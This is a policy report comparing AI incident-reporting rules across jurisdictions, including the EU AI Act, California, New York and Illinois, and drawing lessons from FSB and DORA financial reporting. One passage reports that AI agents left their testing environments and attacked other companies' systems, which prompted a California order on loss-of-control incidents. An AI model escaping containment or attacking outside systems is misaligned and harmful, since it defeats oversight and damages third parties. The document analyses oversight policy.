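# Harmonizing cross-border incident reporting for serious AI failures and misuse

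## Incident reports, who files them, and what happens at a border

An incident report is a formal account of an event that caused or could have caused harm, sent to an oversight body by someone who knows about the event. Pilots, drug makers, hospitals, nuclear plants and banks all file them. More recently, the European Union, California and New York have passed laws requiring AI companies to report certain serious events. These laws differ on which events count, how quickly the company must report, to whom and in what form. Harmonization means making such rules the same, or similar enough that one report can serve several authorities.

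In *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, a study that draws on nine US industries, Wei and Heim (2025) use "reporting" only for one-way messages from a company, worker or victim to an institution with oversight. They call the exchange of information between companies or authorities "sharing" and its release to the public "disclosure". The distinction matters at a border because a report that a company files in one country reaches officials in another only if the first authority shares or publishes it, or if the company files again.

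### Who files a report

*An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting* (Dixon and Frase, 2024), written for a research centre at Georgetown University, sorts reporting systems by who files and whether they must. Under mandatory reporting, regulations name the organizations that must report and the events they must report, usually to a government agency, and organizations that fail to report may face legal consequences. Under voluntary reporting, an agency or professional body invites individuals and groups to report and often publishes guidelines. Public reporting, which the paper calls citizen reporting, is open to anyone, including journalists and watchdog groups. According to *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), reporting is usually mandatory for businesses and voluntary for users and the public.

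Mandatory rules generally cover severe harm, which is rare, so they miss most of the smaller events from which companies could learn. Voluntary systems suffer from underreporting. Dixon and Frase compare two systems that took reports from hospitals in New York State. The state's mandatory system logged 11,028 adverse events between 1998 and 2003, while a national voluntary system run by the Joint Commission, an accreditation body, received 176 from the state over a similar period. That ratio of about sixty to one probably overstates the underreporting, because the Joint Commission wanted only events that ended in death, permanent harm or severe temporary harm, and this narrower definition may account for a good part of the gap.

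Members of the public tend to complain to the business they dealt with directly. In a European Commission poll that Wei and Heim cite, consumers with a faulty product told the retailer or service provider 81% of the time, the manufacturer 26% of the time and a government agency 10% of the time.

For AI, volunteers still do most of the reporting, according to *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026). They fill public databases with news stories and submissions from readers. Developers are far better placed to report because they can collect comprehensive data on their own systems, as *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) points out. This is the main reason to require them to report by law. But developers also miss some incidents. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) cites a study by Yan and colleagues of cloud services that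 run generative AI, in which people, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3% of the incidents. Dixon and Frase therefore want all three channels open at once, and Wei and Heim also doubt that a mandate alone is enough.

### What the reports are for

Authorities can use an incident report in four ways. The most urgent is emergency response, since officials who learn a few facts about an attack within hours can warn other likely targets and organize help. Supervision is slower, as officials assess whether the company had reasonable safeguards and whether to order changes or impose a penalty. Reports can also help companies learn from each other's failures, so that a fault in one firm's system prompts others to check theirs. This requires reports that explain the causes of many events and describe them in the same way. Finally, reports can support public accountability, but only if they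 are published so that victims, journalists and legislators can judge what happened.

Financial supervisors collect reports of cyber incidents at banks for most of these purposes. The Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates national financial authorities, surveyed its members in 2022 and published the results in *Recommendations to Achieve Greater Convergence in Cyber Incident Reporting* (2023). Of the authorities that answered, 96% use reports to understand or coordinate incidents that affect the whole sector, 87% to help manage the effects at the institutions concerned, and 83% to judge those institutions' risks and capabilities. The survey also found that 87% pool the data to follow trends and 78% use it to look for weaknesses in their own rules. Only 13% help with the technical repair.

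That list omits public accountability, which is part of the checklist for national AI reporting systems in *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026). Two of the checklist's six tests are whether officials have published records of specific AI incidents since 2024 and whether they have responded to incidents in the public databases. The other four cover an official channel, a legal duty to report, the inclusion of events that nearly caused harm, and formal arrangements for sharing information with other institutions or the public.

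Wei and Heim found that one reporting system rarely serves both learning and accountability, because the two call for opposite designs. A company that expects a fine has a reason to report late, incompletely or not at all. US aviation splits the job between two agencies. NASA, which does not regulate airlines, runs a confidential reporting system for pilots and other aviation staff. The regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration, cannot use those reports to punish anyone, with certain exceptions.

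The punitive route may have benefits too. Wei and Heim cite a finding by Kesari that laws requiring companies to report cybersecurity incidents to state attorneys general cut consumers' complaints of identity theft by 10.1% on average, possibly because the prospect of reporting made companies more careful. Officials can also learn from mandatory reports. New York officials used their hospital reports to write new procedures against operating on the wrong patient or the wrong part of the body, and Dixon and Frase give 25 such events for 2002 and 17 for 2003. A fall of eight in one year could be chance, so this is weak evidence at best.

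### The words in a reporting rule

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body, defines an AI incident as an event in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system leads to harm. The harms it lists are injury to health, disruption of critical infrastructure, violations of rights, and harm to property, communities or the environment (Perset, Aranda and Rispal, 2025, *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents*).

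Some definitions also include near misses, events that could have caused serious harm but did not. Wei and Heim's example is a political deepfake that social media platforms remove before it spreads. They place near misses on a scale from danger to damage. In the case of a cyberattack, a model that can write malicious code is a hazard, and its public release creates a hazardous situation. If a customer then uses the model to attack a hospital, the attack is a near miss if the hospital's defences hold and a harm event if they fail. Wei and Heim count only near misses and harm events as incidents, because hazards and hazardous situations are conditions in which nothing has happened yet.

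Near misses are valuable mostly because they are so common. In one hospital study that Wei and Heim cite, 82% of the reported safety incidents caused no harm and fewer than 1% caused major harm. Firms gain little by voluntarily reporting such events, so *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* suggests liability protection, or credit with the regulator, for those that do.

Misuse is harm that someone deliberately uses an AI system to cause, while a failure lies in the system itself. Wei and Heim mention a case of misuse, in which criminals used general-purpose AI to help carry out a $25.6 million scam, and a failure, in which AI accidentally deleted all of a company's code. Older safety rules were developed around accidents, and a definition limited to unintended harm would exclude the scam. Wei and Heim chose a definition based on effects partly for this reason.

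The threshold is the level of harm or risk above which a company must report an incident to the authorities. Incidents above it are called "serious incidents" in EU law and "critical safety incidents" in California and New York. The receiving authority is the public body to which the company must send its report.

The reporting window is the time a company has to file its first report, and the trigger is the moment the window opens. The trigger may be the incident itself, its detection, or the finding that it crosses the threshold, and this choice can matter more than the length of the window. The FSB describes two banking rules with different triggers. The Reserve Bank of India wants a report within two to six hours of detection, while US banking agencies allow up to 36 hours from when the bank determines that the incident is serious enough to report. If a bank detects an attack on Monday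 at 09:00 and determines on Thursday at 09:00 that it is serious enough to report, its report is due by 15:00 on Monday in India and by 21:00 on Friday in the United States.

Under phased reporting, a company sends a short first report, then updates, then a final report on causes. In the FSB's version, the first report gives the time of detection, possible causes, immediate effects, steps taken so far and a contact person, and the final report covers root causes and lessons. The first report lets officials decide whether they need to step in while the company's engineers are still investigating.

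A taxonomy is an agreed set of categories for sorting incidents by cause, harm or type of system. Sidhu and colleagues give a good reason to treat taxonomies and definitions as separate problems, though people sometimes conflate them. A definition determines who must report, so two conflicting definitions give a company conflicting duties. Different taxonomies can coexist, since one may sort incidents by what went wrong and another by who was hurt.

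### Why borders matter

A general-purpose model is an AI model that can do many kinds of tasks, like the language models behind chatbots. Other companies build products on it. A frontier developer is a company that trains the most capable of these models. US state laws define frontier developers by the computing power used in training, and add duties for those above a revenue threshold.

The United States already has a road-safety agency that collects reports of crashes involving driver-assistance software. A general-purpose model can contribute to harm in a bank, a hospital or an election, and there may be no obvious agency to notify. The developer also serves the same model to customers all over the world, so a weakness found in one country can be exploited everywhere on the same day, and the people harmed may live far from anyone who could fix it.

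When a model plays a part in taking down a hospital's computers, the hospital may not know that a model was involved. Its national authority hears from hospitals in its own country. The developer can look up what a customer typed but may not know what the customer did with the answer. Sidhu and colleagues, who also consider cloud providers, partner companies and downstream developers, plausibly conclude that no single actor sees all the signs of harm.

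Differences between reporting rules make it harder for authorities to combine incident reports. If two authorities receive reports of the same attack on different days, in different forms and under different definitions, their officials may not realize it is the same attack, and may count it differently. Sidhu and colleagues list as an open problem whether harm from one model, spread over many people or many separate deployments, is one incident or many. Banks have had a similar problem for years. The FSB (2023) observed that one cyber incident can trigger several reporting duties, while authorities "receive heterogeneous information for a given incident".

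Another, simpler argument for common rules is that they help a country learn from harm that happened elsewhere. Perset and colleagues make this argument, and in March 2025 they urged governments to agree on a common framework before setting up their own schemes, because aligning them afterwards would be costly and inefficient. California and New York have since written their own rules into law, so some of that cost is now unavoidable.

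### A fictional case

A frontier developer in California has annual revenue of more than $500 million and sells access to its model in the European Union and in New York. At 09:00 Coordinated Universal Time (UTC) on Monday 1 March 2027, criminals use the model to shut down hospital systems in Germany and New York. It is 10:00 in Berlin, 04:00 in New York and 01:00 in California. The developer learns about the attack in stages.

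| Time (UTC) | Hours since the attack | Event |
|---|---|---|
| Monday 1 March, 09:00 | 0 | Criminals shut down hospital systems in Germany and New York |
| Wednesday 3 March, 09:00 | 48 | The developer's monitoring flags the criminals' account |
| Thursday 4 March, 09:00 | 72 | The developer confirms that its model played a role |
| Friday 5 March, 09:00 | 96 | The developer learns that one patient in Germany has died |

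That is version A, in which the criminals were customers and used the model through the developer's own service.

In version B, the attackers ran a stolen copy of the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Anybody with the weights and enough computing power can run the model on their own machines, where the developer cannot watch them or cut them off. The attack, the death and the hours in the table stay the same, and only Wednesday's alert changes. There is no customer account to flag, and the developer's monitoring instead picks up a sign that somebody has copied the weights.

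## What financial supervisors learned from trying to align incident reporting

International banks have long faced a problem that AI developers face now, because one event can require them to report to several authorities under different rules. To address this, the FSB, at the request of the G20 group of large economies, has tried to persuade authorities worldwide to make their rules more similar. The European Union has passed a law imposing one set of rules on its financial sector.

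### From a stocktake to sixteen recommendations

The Financial Stability Board (FSB) began by comparing existing reporting rules. Its *Cyber Incident Reporting* (2021) draws on more than 80 responses from authorities in nearly all FSB member jurisdictions and some other countries. Most regimes asked for the same basic facts, such as when the incident happened, how it was detected, what caused it and whom it affected. They differed on which events count, how to measure severity, how soon a firm must report and what the authority does with the information. Some authorities used "cyber incident" so loosely that it could cover any observable occurrence in a computer system. Deadlines ranged from "as soon as identified" to 48 hours or longer.

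The same stocktake gives little reason to expect that a shared vocabulary will spread by itself. The FSB published a glossary, the Cyber Lexicon, in 2018. Three years later, many authorities used it in their guidance or internal reports, but only a few had adopted its definition of "cyber incident". The others kept their own definitions, typically in regulations or guidelines. Authorities seem willing to adopt shared terms except where a definition determines who has to report.

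Many authorities required their own banks to report incidents at foreign branches and subsidiaries, but only a few required the bank to tell the authority in the country where the branch was.

In early 2022 the Financial Stability Board (FSB) surveyed its members in more detail, and in October it published draft recommendations for comment. The FSB's *Achieving Greater Convergence in Cyber Incident Reporting* (2023) summarizes the 22 written replies. Some respondents wanted a single model with prescribed triggers and phases. Others asked for a "safe harbour", a guarantee that nobody could use a report in legal proceedings against the firm that filed it. The FSB declined to standardize thresholds. In response to the safe harbour request, it only encouraged authorities to treat shared information constructively and not punitively.

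The exercise was cautious, as one change between the draft and final versions shows. The Financial Stability Board's 2022 consultation draft, *Achieving Greater Convergence in Cyber Incident Reporting*, asked authorities to explore ways of getting firms to report incidents that had not yet crossed the reporting threshold but probably would. The final text asks them to "consider" adjusting their wording to encourage prompt reports, and leaves out near misses.

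The FSB issued the final sixteen recommendations in April 2023. They bind nobody, and an authority that ignores all sixteen breaks no rule.

### One incident at one bank

To show the burden these differences create, the FSB worked through the case of an unnamed bank that regulators class as important to the global financial system, with large operations in Europe and the United States. If a cyber incident triggers reporting duties everywhere the bank operates, its staff must speak to five or more authorities, write 7 to 13 reports, complete 12 to 14 initial forms and enter details into 5 to 9 online portals within the first 72 hours. If none of these tasks overlap, that makes at least 29 tasks, and possibly more than 40.

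A fairly small team of incident responders checks each report for technical accuracy while trying to contain the attack. Each report also tends to bring follow-up questions from the authority that receives it. The actual workload is heavier, because the case covers only financial authorities and not others such as data protection agencies.

It is a worst case, however, and the bank helped to write it. The FSB gives no figures for how often an incident triggers every duty at once or how much the paperwork delays the repair. Dembosky, Gesser and colleagues, lawyers who advise companies on such reports, write in *Lessons from The Financial Stability Board's Report on Cyber Incident Reporting* that even a fairly minor incident may require notices to dozens of regulators. They add that firms cannot simply hire more staff, because the world is short of about 3.4 million information security professionals.

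### Why thresholds and first deadlines stayed apart

The FSB rejected the idea of easing this burden with one threshold and one deadline for everybody, because authorities have different jobs. The 2022 survey found that their reasons for collecting reports overlap heavily, but an authority's legal mandate also determines when it needs them. Bank Indonesia wanted payment firms to report a disruption within an hour of it happening. The Australian Prudential Regulation Authority, which oversees the soundness of banks and insurers, allowed up to 72 hours after the firm became aware of an incident. The difference makes sense because a stalled payment system can delay other people's payments the same day, while a judgement about a firm's soundness can usually wait a few days.

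Mandates matter less once the emergency is over, so the FSB saw more room to align intermediate and final reports, which a bank could then send to several authorities at the same time. It also saw room to align the facts that authorities ask for, since their lists are already similar, and it proposed a common format called FIRE that deliberately leaves out thresholds. It also suggested that an authority might accept the report a bank already files with its main supervisor, a form of recognition.

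Vocabulary was the other candidate for alignment. When the Financial Stability Board (FSB) revised its definition of "cyber incident", respondents disagreed about whether to limit it to malicious acts. The FSB kept accidents in the definition because most authorities already used the term that way.

Differences in mandates explain some of the variation, but not all of it. The 2021 stocktake often traced differences in thresholds to the lack of an established method for measuring how severe a cyber incident is. Without one, even authorities with identical mandates could end up with different thresholds, which they could fix by agreeing on a method.

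### Interpretation risk and late reports

Firms can interpret the same reporting threshold differently. The FSB calls this interpretation risk, a mismatch between what an authority expects and what a firm understands. It leads firms to report too much, too little or too late. The risk is greatest where a rule requires firms to report "material" incidents but leaves them to judge which incidents qualify, and a notable number of the surveyed authorities had such rules. Very detailed criteria also have a drawback, because staff must work through them during an emergency.

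The Hong Kong Monetary Authority sets no numerical threshold for all banks, but it publishes examples of incidents it does and does not want reported. For instance, banks should generally report an attack on their wholesale payment instructions even if it fails.

Firms also report late for reasons that clearer rules would not fix. Some fear damage to their reputation or closer scrutiny from their supervisor. In others, employees do not trust the organization enough to pass bad news upwards, or internal reporting procedures are poor. Suppliers may be slow to share what they know. In the first hours, a bank often does not know what has happened, because an intrusion may cause no downtime and the attackers may hide its effects. The FSB lists these causes but does not estimate how much each one matters, so it is hard to say whether clearer rules or gentler supervision would help more.

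The developer in the fictional case is in this position on Wednesday 3 March 2027. Its monitoring has flagged an account, but it will not know until Thursday that its model played a role in the hospital attack. The FSB advises that a firm can report before it is certain, once the incident looks reasonably likely to cross the threshold, and "downgrade" the incident later if it turns out to be minor. Several financial authorities already ask banks to do this by word of mouth. The advice will only work if firms trust the authority not to treat an early report as an admission of fault.

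### One binding rulebook in the European Union

Since 17 January 2025, the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has applied one threshold and one set of deadlines to 20 types of financial firm, from banks to crypto-asset providers, a uniformity the FSB judged impossible worldwide. A firm must file its first report within four hours of classifying an incident as major, and no later than 24 hours after becoming aware of it. An intermediate report is due within 72 hours and a final report within a further month.

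The test for a "major" incident is in the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/1772* (2024). The incident must first affect critical services, and a successful break-in to the firm's systems counts as doing so automatically. If an attacker has broken in and the access may lead to data losses, the incident is major without any further test. Any other incident is major if it meets at least two of these six thresholds:

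| Criterion | Any one of these is enough to meet it |
|---|---|
| Clients, counterparties and transactions | More than 10% of the service's clients, or more than 100,000 clients; more than 30% of financial counterparties; more than 10% of the usual daily number or value of transactions; or a client or counterparty of particular importance |
| Reputation | Media coverage; repeated complaints from different clients; likely failure to meet regulatory requirements; likely loss of clients with a material effect on the business |
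| Duration and downtime | An incident longer than 24 hours, or more than 2 hours of downtime in systems that support critical functions |
| Geographical spread | Effects in two or more member states |
| Data losses | Damage to data that harms the firm's business objectives or its ability to meet regulatory requirements |
| Economic impact | Costs and losses that exceed €100,000 or are likely to |

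The Commission added the absolute client threshold mainly for large firms, because a bank with five million clients could lock out 400,000 of them and stay below the 10% threshold.

DORA also requires firms to report small incidents as one major incident if they share an apparent root cause, occur at least twice within six months, and together pass the test. Suppose the same faulty component disrupts a bank's payment service in March and again in May. Each outage costs €60,000 and affects clients in two member states. On its own, each outage meets only the threshold for geographical spread. Together they cost €120,000, which also meets the economic threshold, so the bank has to report them. Firms must look for such patterns every month, although the rule exempts the smallest firms.

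DORA's rule for adding up incidents is probably its most interesting idea for AI, because a flaw in a model may do a little harm in many places. The rule partly answers a question that Sidhu and colleagues left open, whether scattered harm from one model is one incident or many. But it only adds up incidents within one firm, so if the same fault hits ten banks, each bank assesses its own share.

### What the first year produced

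The three European Supervisory Authorities (ESAs), which cover banking, insurance and securities markets, published the first annual figures in June 2026 in their *2025 Report on major ICT-related incidents*. Financial firms reported 3,383 major incidents in 2025, or 0.18 for each firm under DORA. More than 60% of the incidents occurred at banks and another 16% at payment firms. About a third had effects in more than one country, and about 8% affected more than ten. Firms classed 51% of the incidents as system failures and only 10% as cybersecurity incidents. In 29% of cases the failure was at a third party, such as a supplier or an infrastructure provider.

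The total counts incidents firm by firm, so one event can appear in it many times. On 27 February 2025 a hardware fault stopped TARGET2, the main payment system of the euro area's central banks, for about ten hours. Every firm for which this qualified as a major incident had to report it separately. The blackout in Spain and Portugal on 28 April had the same effect. Both events produced peaks in the monthly figures that could be mistaken for a run of separate failures.

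Data quality was uneven even though every firm used the same template. About 15% of the incidents that firms notified in 2025 had no final report by 5 February 2026, and the ESAs left these out of the analysis. Firms reported zero costs for almost 40% of the incidents, which the ESAs doubt because staff time spent on an incident counts as a cost. Firms left the cost field blank for another 15%, and some typed dates into a field meant for sums of money. One firm applied the classification criteria differently from the others for much of the year, which inflated its sector's total. The ESAs attribute such problems to the early stage of the regime and are introducing automatic checks.

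Almost 60% of major incidents affected fewer than 1,000 clients or none at all, and the ESAs suggest this is because firms detect and contain trouble quickly. The Association for Financial Markets in Europe (AFME), which lobbies for large banks, thinks the reporting thresholds are too low and only loosely connected to actual impact. The 60% figure fits both explanations equally well. The ESAs also take the small share of cybersecurity incidents as a sign that safeguards work, but firms could equally be missing attacks or sorting them into another category.

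AFME's complaints are specific enough to be useful, although its members bear the cost of reporting and have every reason to want less of it. AFME's *DORA Incident Reporting* (2025), which covers the first two quarters, argued that the rule on recurring incidents should go because it forced banks to analyse trivial events. *DORA Incident Reporting* (2026) called for removing the downtime and economic criteria and raising the geographical threshold from two member states to three. Most AFME members had reported incidents in cross-border payment systems that had little or no effect on clients in either country. AFME's objection that the ESAs had ignored the work of sorting through incidents that turn out not to be reportable seems fair. However, the 2026 paper gives the yearly average of 0.18 reports per firm as a monthly figure.

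The 2025 paper describes a more worrying problem for anyone who hopes to harmonize rules by law. Some national authorities decided for themselves that incidents reported to them were not major and did not pass them on to the European Central Bank, so other countries' authorities did not hear of them. If AFME is right, the single threshold had already become several in practice, this time because authorities interpreted it differently.

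Binding rules did not make reporting a habit at every firm. In July 2025 a cyberattack cut off thousands of customers of Post, Luxembourg's telecoms provider, for almost eight hours. The next day the financial supervisor published a sharply worded reminder of the duty to report incidents, according to the Lëtzebuerger Journal's *Angesichts von Dora sucht der Finanzsektor nach Routine*.

Other EU laws require reports of the same events as DORA. The Commission has proposed a single entry point for cyber incident reports under all of these laws, on the principle of "report once, share many", according to the European Parliament's *Simplification of the digital legislative framework*. Several governments reject the idea, citing its complexity and the risks to national security, according to Agence Europe's *Trade secrets, rules on cookies and reporting of cyber incidents*. Luxembourg's bankers'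 association, the ABBL, argues that a shared portal would not solve the main difficulty, which is that the laws differ in their definitions, triggers and duties to assess an incident. The FSB's worldwide findings were similar.

### How far the comparison with AI holds

With some 19,000 firms and thousands of incidents a year, financial supervisors can look for patterns and publish anonymous totals. There are only a few frontier AI developers, so they might file very few reports in a year, and outsiders could probably guess which company each one came from. But interpretation risk should be easier to manage than in finance, because an authority can call every developer it supervises and quickly clear up misunderstandings.

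Banks also need a licence to operate, and supervisors have watched them for decades. A supervisor can inspect a bank and compare its internal log of incidents with the ones it reported, as the FSB recommends. Banks and payment firms in the EU had been reporting major payment incidents since 2018, which the ESAs give as one reason why those two sectors report the most. AI developers have had little time to get used to reporting, and their new authorities have little to check the reports against. A low number of reports in the first years will therefore be poor evidence that few incidents occurred. The DORA data still has gaps after seven years of practice in the sectors that report most, which suggests that early AI reports will have many gaps too.

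The comparison with finance is weakest on who is harmed. DORA's thresholds mostly measure an incident's effects on the reporting firm, including its clients, downtime and costs. Suppose a rule copied from DORA applied to the developer in the fictional case. In version A, the criminals are customers and the developer's service works as it should. Nobody has compromised its systems, so the developer would have no incident to report, even after a patient has died. In version B, somebody has broken in and copied the weights, which would be a major incident as soon as the developer discovered it, whether or not anybody ever used the copy. The rule would work reasonably well for theft but fail for misuse, so a law on AI incidents needs thresholds that measure harm to other people.

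Financial and AI reporting rules can also place the duty at opposite ends of the supply chain. Under DORA the bank reports, and when the fault lies with a supplier, the bank may not know the cause. AFME complains that its members have to report root causes they cannot find out, and gives the TARGET2 outage as an example. When a law makes the AI developer report, the duty falls on the supplier, which can examine its own model but has to learn about the damage from hospitals, the authorities or the news.

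## Which laws now require reports of AI incidents

As of December 2026, a company that trains frontier models must report serious incidents to the European Commission and to California. From 1 January 2027 it must also report them to New York and Illinois. No US federal law requires such reports. China covers AI services under a general rule on cybersecurity incidents and a clause in its rules on generative AI. Many other countries have only guidance or nothing.

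The table lists the main duties. India and South Korea appear as examples of countries that rely on older reporting systems.

| Rule | Who must report | Receiving authority | Applies from | Penalty for not reporting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk | European AI Office and, as appropriate, national authorities | 2 August 2025; fines possible from 2 August 2026 | Up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
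| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk AI systems | National market surveillance authority; AI Office for some providers | In practice, December 2027 at the earliest | Administrative fines |
| California, SB 53 | All frontier developers | Office of Emergency Services | 1 January 2026 | Up to $1 million per violation, large developers only |
| New York, RAISE Act | All frontier developers | DIGIT, an office in the Department of Financial Services | 1 January 2027 | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million for later violations |
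| Illinois, SB 315 | Frontier developers | Emergency management agency and Attorney General | 1 January 2027 | Civil penalties similar to California's |
| China, cybersecurity incident reporting measures | Network operators, including companies that offer AI online | Usually the provincial cyberspace office | 1 November 2025 | Penalties under cybersecurity law, heavier for concealment |
| China, generative AI measures | Providers of generative AI services to the public | The competent authorities | 15 August 2023 | Warnings, orders to correct, suspension of the service |
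| India, intermediary rules | Online platforms and other intermediaries | The authority responsible for the offence | 2026 | Loss of protection from liability for users' content |
| South Korea, financial-sector AI guidelines | Financial companies | Financial supervisor | 2026 | None; the guidelines are voluntary |

### The European Union's two duties

Article 55 of the EU's AI Act covers providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk, the Act's term for models capable enough to cause harm on a large scale. A provider is the company that develops a model or system and puts it on the market under its own name. The Act presumes that a model belongs in this class if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. The European AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces these rules, can exempt a model above that threshold or add one below it. The threshold in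 the US state laws is ten times higher, at 10^26 operations, so a company whose model falls between the two could have to report incidents to the EU but not to California.

The Act gives little detail on how to report. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the Commission published in 2025, sets out the steps, but signing it is voluntary. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI have signed the part on safety and security. Meta declined and has to show by other means that it complies with Article 55. Breaking the Code is not an offence in itself, but a signatory that ignores its reporting commitments loses the easiest way to prove that it has met the legal duty.

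Article 73 of the EU AI Act covers AI systems that the Act classes as high-risk, such as those used in hiring, credit scoring and medical devices. The provider reports an incident to the market surveillance authority (the national body that checks products on sale) in the country where it happened.

The Digital Omnibus on AI, a 2026 law that amends the AI Act, changed who receives incident reports and when the high-risk rules start. A defined class of providers, mainly companies that build a high-risk system on their own general-purpose model, now reports directly to the AI Office instead of going through a member state, according to *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026). The omnibus also moved the start of the high-risk rules from August 2026 to December 2027 for stand-alone systems, and to August 2028 for AI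 inside regulated products. Article 73 is formally binding law in force, as Schwab and colleagues classify it, but companies will have little to report under it before the high-risk rules apply, so Article 55 is the EU duty that matters now.

### American states and the federal government

California's SB 53, which took effect on 1 January 2026, requires every frontier developer to report critical safety incidents to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES), according to the statute's text on Counsel Stack, a legal database. Developers and members of the public can submit reports through the office's online portal (Cal OES, *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*). If an incident puts people in imminent danger of death or serious injury, the developer must warn an authority that can act, such as the police. The statute does not require this authority to be Californian,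 so the developer could in principle warn one abroad.

California requires frontier developers to report incidents, but under *Cal. Business and Professions Code § 22757.15*, only large frontier developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million, face a civil penalty for failing to report. Only the Attorney General can sue for the penalty. A well-funded laboratory that has trained a frontier model but has little revenue must still report, although it is not subject to this penalty.

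Under SB 53, the Office of Emergency Services may also designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document whose reporting requirements are at least as strict as California's. A developer that declares it will follow the designated document meets California's requirements by doing so, even if that document doesn't require a report to California. The provision covers only federal rules, so a report to the European AI Office or to New York would not qualify.

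California may soon require developers to report more kinds of incidents. *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies* (Kuang, 2026) reported that Governor Gavin Newsom was under pressure in September 2026 after AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic left their testing environments and attacked other companies' systems. His *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026) gave state agencies until 16 November to recommend changes to the law, including a definition of reportable incidents that covers a range of cases where developers lose control of a model. The order did not change any developer's reporting duty.

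The recommendations, which the governor's office summarized on 18 November in *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), include expanded incident reporting, baseline standards for all AI companies and state power to shut down a dangerous model in an emergency. They are still proposals, and Newsom leaves office in January. His successor, Xavier Becerra, has pledged to move quickly on legislation, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026).

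New York's RAISE Act requires all frontier developers to report critical safety incidents, but only the large ones must register with the state and publish a safety framework (Bot Mutiny, *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters*, 2026). DIGIT, a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services, runs the registration and will oversee incident reporting. On 17 November, the Attorney General announced a unit to enforce the act (EconoTimes, *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act*, 2026). Fines reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones (Chip Dispatch, *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal*, 2026). It is less clear whether the state can use the reports in the first months, since DIGIT got its first full-time employee only in September 2026 (Spangler, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time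 hire, Gov. Hochul announces*, 2026).

Illinois's SB 315 takes effect on the same day and requires developers to report incidents to the state's emergency management agency and its Attorney General. From 2028, large developers must also hire an independent auditor every year to review their safety frameworks and transparency reports. The duty to report incidents is in a different part of the law, so the audits will give Illinois little more than other states have for checking incident reports.

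Congress has not required frontier developers to report incidents, and the main federal effort has been to stop states from regulating AI. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws from a budget bill. That December, President Donald Trump signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. SB 53 still took effect three weeks later, because an executive order cannot repeal a state statute. Kuang wrote in September 2026 that federal regulation was unlikely. If Congress does not act, a foreign authority that wants to compare its reports with American ones will have to deal with each state separately, unless the states pass their reports on to a federal agency.

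In the fictional case, the attack happens in March 2027, when the three state laws and Article 55 apply. If the attack meets each law's definition, the developer has to file with the European AI Office, California and New York, and with two more offices if Illinois's law also covers it. Article 73 does not require another report, because the criminals used a general-purpose model and the high-risk rules do not yet apply. The patient died in Germany, but the developer may not have to report directly to German authorities, because Article 55 requires reports to national authorities only "as appropriate".

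### China's cybersecurity rules

Measures from the Cyberspace Administration of China, the national internet regulator, on reporting cybersecurity incidents took effect on 1 November 2025. They apply to network operators, which include practically anyone who offers a service over the internet in China, and therefore the companies behind online chatbots. Most operators report to the regulator's provincial office, but operators of critical infrastructure report to the agency that oversees their sector and to the police. The regulator can punish a company more severely if it conceals an incident and serious harm follows. It can reduce or waive the penalty if the company had reasonable protections in place and reported on its own initiative.

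These measures cover an AI incident only if it is also a cybersecurity incident, one that damages networks, information systems or the data in them. As under DORA, a Chinese developer would probably have to report the theft in version B of the fictional case but not the misuse in version A, which damaged only the hospitals' systems.

An older rule, China's interim measures on generative AI services, covers part of that gap. Since August 2023 it has required providers to notify the authorities when they discover illegal content or find a user exploiting the service for illegal activities. On paper, this duty to report misuse is broader than any in the EU or the American states because it sets no minimum level of harm. But Chinese law also treats some political speech as illegal content, so many of these reports may concern censorship and be useless to a foreign authority trying to learn about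 dangerous failures.

### Countries without a frontier developer

Schwab and colleagues looked at countries that must govern models built elsewhere. They searched the laws, guidance, strategies and bills of twenty jurisdictions, as of 30 July 2026, for rules on general-purpose AI. The sample counts the EU, France and Germany separately and excludes the United States and China.

The records for twenty jurisdictions include 27 operative provisions on incident reporting, which either impose or recommend some form of report, and 78 confirmed absences. Some jurisdictions must have several absences each, so a count of jurisdictions is more informative. Ten of the twenty have no reporting duty of their own. Canada, Chile, Nigeria, Peru, South Africa, Switzerland, Taiwan and the United Arab Emirates have none at all, and France and Germany rely on EU law.

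The number of AI provisions a country has is a poor guide to whether it asks for incident reports. Schwab and colleagues found 44 provisions on general-purpose AI in the United Kingdom and 45 in Australia, but only two in each country concern reporting. The United Arab Emirates has 32 provisions, none of them on reporting, while Israel has eight, three of them on reporting.

The researchers then checked whether each provision names the four things a reporting duty needs to work in practice: a recipient, a trigger, a deadline and a consequence for failing to report. Most name a recipient but leave the trigger, the deadline or both undefined, and 19 of the 27 state no consequence. Only three have both a deadline and a consequence. Two are in EU law: Article 73 and the omnibus clause that sends some Article 73 reports to the AI Office. The third is a Brazilian resolution that requires courts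 to report adverse events involving generative AI.

Article 55 fails this test because it requires reports "without undue delay" and sets no fixed period. Schwab and colleagues argue that without a stated period, there is no point at which a company breaches the duty. This seems too strict, because a company that never reports has breached Article 55 on any reading, and the AI Office can fine it. The missing period does make lateness harder to prove. SB 53, which the study leaves out, passes the same test only in part. It has all four elements for large developers, but its penalty clause does not cover smaller ones.

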